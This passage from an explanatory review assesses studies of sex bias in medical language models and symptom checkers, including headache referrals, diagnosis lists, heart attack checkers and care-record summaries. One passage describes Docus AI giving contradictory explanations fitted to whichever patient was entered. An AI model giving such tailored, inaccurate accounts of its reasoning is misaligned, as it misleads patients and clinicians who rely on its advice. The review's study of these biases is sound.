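| Risk from delay, if delay never harms patients with IIH | 2% | 10% |
| Risk from delay, if it harms 10% of patients with IIH | 11% | 15% |

Both patients should be sent, because IIH can permanently damage the optic nerve, and that danger puts both well above the threshold at which doctors would act. The woman's risk is still lower than the man's, and the base rate would justify sending only him if IIH could safely wait. A base rate justifies less urgency only when the more common diagnosis is safer to leave and the remaining risk falls below the threshold.

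The defence is weaker because a clot in the veins that drain the brain causes much the same symptoms. Such a clot is an emergency, and it is also more common in young women than in young men, largely because of pregnancy and hormonal contraception. Taken together, the relevant base rates give reasons for both more and less concern about the young woman.

Wong did not ask doctors to judge the same cases and accepts that the test cannot show which referral rate is closer to correct. Many answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment also called for prompt or urgent evaluation, but the three categories do not record that urgency. A same-day eye clinic may also serve a patient better than a crowded emergency room. The results are still hard to defend as good medicine, because one model sent a woman to the emergency room 7% of the time at age 25 and every time at 38, and base rates do not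 change that sharply between those ages.

The test also doesn't show where the models learned the pattern. Wong attributes it to the medical literature, which describes IIH as a disease of young women. That description is accurate, so the gap need not come from records of unequal care.

### Guessing a patient's sex and listing diagnoses

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* used many more cases, with 50 invented patients across 44 specialties and ten runs of each version. In one experiment, the cases did not state the patient's sex and the models had to guess it. In another, they could decline to guess. These are the results at a temperature of 0.5.

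| Model | Guessed "female" when forced to choose | Declined when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

Three models leaned female and one leaned male. If all four had learned the same pattern from a shared medical literature, they should have leaned the same way, so the differences suggest that developers' choices of text or post-training matter too. The skews are also less certain than they look. The researchers' confidence interval for GPT-4o mini, 66% to 75%, treats ten runs of one case as ten separate cases. If a model gives nearly the same guess every time, there are effectively only 50 observations, and the interval widens to about 57% to 83%. The leanings of DeepSeek and Claude could then be chance.

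Every model labelled every psychiatric case female and every cardiology case male. But the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so at most five were psychiatric, and probably only one or two. Because four models each ran every case ten times, one or two cases would produce 40 or 80 identical answers. The result could reflect a stereotype about psychiatric patients in general, or only the particular illness the researchers described.

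In the part of the study closest to clinical work, the researchers asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses for a patient described as a man or a woman. They combined ten runs into one list for each, and the man's and woman's lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. They measured overlap by dividing the number of diagnoses on both lists by the number on either. For example, if the lists are the same except that the man's has pneumonia where the woman's has anxiety, they share four of six different diagnoses, and the overlap is 0.67. (The paper's own example counts five different diagnoses instead of six and so arrives at 0.80.) At a temperature of 0.5, the average overlap was between 0.66 and 0.78, so lists that differed usually did so by one or two diagnoses.

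The researchers did not compare two lists for the same sex, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. If a model always lists the same four diagnoses and picks the fifth at random from two equally plausible ones, half of all pairs will differ even when both patients are men. Chance clearly plays some part, because GPT-4o mini's overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.50 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Combining ten runs reduces this randomness but does not remove it. A difference in the fifth diagnosis may matter little unless that diagnosis would have prompted a test.

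### Heart attacks with and without chest pressure

Women with a heart attack are more likely than men to have no chest pressure, so a tool trained mainly on men's symptoms should do worst on heart attacks without it. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) entered each of four cases into three websites, once for "John" and once for "Jane", both in their forties. Only Docus AI generates its answers with a language model. Ada asks follow-up questions, and Isabel returns a ranked list from a typed description. The table shows where a heart attack, or the wider category of acute coronary syndrome, appeared in each website's answers.

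| | Chest pressure, John | Chest pressure, Jane | No chest pressure, John | No chest pressure, Jane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus AI | High probability | High probability | High probability | Moderate probability |
| Ada | 1st, 50% | 1st, 40% | 3rd, 6% | 5th, 3% |

Isabel's apparent reversal in Jane's favour is smaller than it looks. Without chest pressure among the symptoms, it listed a tear in a heart artery first for John. Such tears cause heart attacks, so both patients' lists began with a heart emergency. Ada's lower figures for Jane could be a fair use of base rates, since fewer women than men in their forties have heart attacks. Ada gave both patients the same advice about how urgently to seek care.

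Docus AI's answer is harder to excuse because its explanations contradict each other. Its explanation for John's high probability was that such symptoms occur "especially in males", and for Jane's moderate one that they occur "especially in women". Its advice called immediate medical attention crucial for John but prompt evaluation important for Jane. The explanations look like text fitted to whichever patient the form described, and anyone who read only one of the two reports would not notice the contradiction.

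The other cases produced no consistent disadvantage for women. For a clot in the lungs, Docus AI ranked the right diagnosis first for Jane and second for John, while Ada ranked it first for John and third for Jane. In three of the twelve pairs, John and Jane received the same leading diagnoses with the same probabilities. But Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each version only once and always entered John first, so any single difference could be chance. Their study shows what such differences look like but gives almost no information about how common they are.

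Zack, Lehman and colleagues used many more runs in an earlier test of GPT-4, *Coding Inequity* (first posted in 2023). They took a written case from an experiment on cardiologists and ran it 200 times for each sex. GPT-4 rated a stress test, which records the heart during exercise, as highly important in 70.5% of the runs for men and 57.5% of those for women. It also gave men a slightly higher average score for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries (5.3 against 5.0 out of 10). The cardiologists had also favoured men for angiography, but not for stress tests. A more recent study, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), tested GPT-4o on real patient notes and also concluded that women were at a disadvantage.

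### Results across many cases

Heart disease may be an unusually stereotyped subject. Zack and colleagues also gave GPT-4 nineteen teaching cases in which the patient's sex should not change the diagnosis. In four of them, sex significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis. In a case of a clot in the lungs, GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher for women (average rank 7.5, versus 8.6 for men), an error doctors are said to make with women's chest pain. Other answers disadvantaged men. GPT-4 was more inclined to agree that a man was exaggerating his pain after an operation, and that a man was abusing an opioid painkiller.

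Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on the same nineteen cases. They varied the patient's ethnicity, education, income and insurance as well as sex, which gave 1,200 answers per sex for each case. Sex changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in eight cases, but in no consistent direction. In the acid reflux case, the models ranked the correct diagnosis higher for women (3.2 against 4.0) but ranked a clot in the lungs, the more dangerous possibility, higher for men (5.7 against 6.4). When the models left the correct diagnosis out of their top three more often for one sex, it was usually for men.

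The models' treatment recommendations are closer to the disparities in care. The Chinese models recommended scans equally often for men and women, but their agreement ratings for treating pain, on a five-point scale, were higher for men than for women (4.25 versus 4.12 in one case and 3.24 versus 3.07 in another). That matches the direction researchers have reported for morphine in emergency departments, but differences this small may not change any prescriptions.

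Unlike most of these tests, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had doctors answer the same altered cases as the models. Ten doctors and five models decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to be seen, or needed a test or referral. A language model had rewritten some cases to swap the patient's gender and others to remove it. The researchers scored every answer against the majority view of three doctors who had read the original. After the gender changes, doctors' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points on any of the three questions. The models' average falls ranged from 2.2 points for Llama 3.3 to 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1.

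The comparison probably understates the doctors' advantage. On the original cases, each doctor's own vote helped to decide the right answer, which raised their starting score and made some fall inevitable. The models' falls are less clearly due to gender. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on whether a patient needed to be seen dropped from 82.8% to 59.6% when the gender was swapped, and to 59.5% when it was removed. If the patient's sex were the cause, deleting it should not have the same effect as reversing it. Some other feature of the rewritten text, such as unfamiliar phrasing, is a likelier explanation. The researchers also report accuracy but not the direction of the errors, so their results can't distinguish a model that became too cautious about women from one that became too relaxed about them.

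The largest test barely addresses men and women. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases, each in 24 versions, and collected 432,000 answers. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 had 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The main findings compare each group with patients whose identity the case does not state. The models rated Black, homeless and transgender patients as slightly more urgent than those patients, and recommended mental health assessments much more often for homeless, bisexual and transgender patients. These biases are toward extra care, some of it unwanted, whereas the disparities reported for women usually involve less care.

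These results are more mixed than those in a widely cited review. *Evaluating and Addressing Demographic Disparities in Medical Large Language Models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. Many of those studies examined something other than clinical decisions, such as the adjectives in recommendation letters, whether models associate brilliance with men, or how Spanish models describe women's bodies. Omar, Sorin and colleagues warn of publication bias, and their search ended in July 2024. Wong cites the review as showing that more than 90% of models are biased, but the figure is a percentage of studies. In the review, researchers who looked for gender bias nearly always reported some, which is unsurprising when each study can examine dozens of outcomes.

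Assigning a gender to the model is a different experiment, though easily confused with these. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told models to act as a male or a female doctor without changing the patients. Switching the doctor's gender left the correctness of a model's answer unchanged in 91% to 97% of 117 cases. The models were less consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant, and Llama 3.1 considered it relevant more often when playing a male doctor.

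### Summaries of care records

Zack and colleagues expected models to show less bias when summarizing a record than when recommending treatment, since a summary only has to repeat what is there. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this by having models summarize male and female versions of the records of 617 older people in London. Llama 3's summaries showed no difference between men and women on any measure. Summaries from Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health and more often played down women's needs.

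Summarizing can introduce gender bias, but a developer can choose a model that summarizes men's and women's records evenly. Bias in a summary may be harder to catch than bias in a recommendation. A social worker can reject a recommendation they disagree with, but one who reads that a woman is managing well has no reason to check her records for falls that the model left out.

### Surgery, psychiatry, transplants and intensive care

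The tests rarely cover the areas where researchers have measured disparities in care. For surgery, the closest is Zack and colleagues' case about angiography, which is a step towards an operation. In none of these studies did researchers ask a model whether a man and a woman with the same arthritis should have a knee replacement, although the script that the Ontario patients memorized would be easy to turn into a prompt.

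Psychiatry is mostly a small part of these tests. It appears as one or two cases in a larger set, a panic attack that Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered into symptom checkers, and a question about mental health assessments from Omar and colleagues. The experiments on personality disorders would be simple to repeat with models. The mixed case from the Dutch study would be especially informative because the patient met too few criteria for any diagnosis.

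Omar and colleagues also come closest to testing intensive care decisions. Their question about treatment offered four options, from going home to an intensive care bed, but they averaged the answers into one score, so the results don't show whether men or women were sent to intensive care more often. The Swedish cases in which doctors recommended intensive care equally often for men and women would be a good test. A model that recommended it more often for men in those cases would have a bias that the doctors did not show.

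None of the studies tests a model on liver or kidney transplants, where the usual test would need changing. Because MELD 3.0 gives women extra points, a model that gave a man and a woman with the same blood results equal priority for a liver transplant would be wrong. A model that recommended the same ventilator breath volume for a man and a woman of equal height would also be wrong, because the recommended volumes differ by about 27 mL. A test that counts any difference between the sexes as bias would penalize models that had learned the correct rules, so researchers need to know the right answer for each patient before they can score the model's answers.

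None of these tests covers the strongest models available in late 2026. Wong's three models are the newest, but they are their developers' cheaper versions. More capable models may use base rates more sensibly, but Wong's results are a reason to check this, because the models there misjudged risk rather than lacked knowledge.

### Whether biased advice changes what clinicians do

A model's bias affects a hospital patient only if a clinician acts on the model's answer. Suppose doctors working without a model would send 80% of both young men and young women with Wong's headache to the emergency room. If they adopted Claude's answer in 30% of cases, they would send 85% of the men and 58% of the women. That 27-point gap is 30% of the model's own 90-point gap, so it depends as much on how often clinicians defer to the model as on how biased the model is.

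Experiments suggest that clinicians often defer to AI models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help, and slightly more often with a good AI model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray the biased model had relied on did not significantly help.

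The form of a biased model's advice affects how much it biases people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions did not depend on the person's race or religion. When a biased model recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence and left the decision to them, the bias largely disappeared.

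Model advice did no visible harm in the experiment most relevant to patient sex. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. After the doctors consulted GPT-4, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The study was small, changed race and sex together, and tested ordinary GPT-4 answers, which may not have been biased in this case.

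None of the three experiments gave clinicians advice that deliberately favoured one sex. Zack and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both doubt that clinicians would notice such a bias, with good reason. A doctor sees one patient at a time, and IIH is a reasonable suggestion for a young woman with a headache. The bias appears only when someone puts the same symptoms in a man's record and compares the answers. Patients who use a symptom checker at home have even less protection, because no clinician reviews the advice before they decide to delay seeking care.
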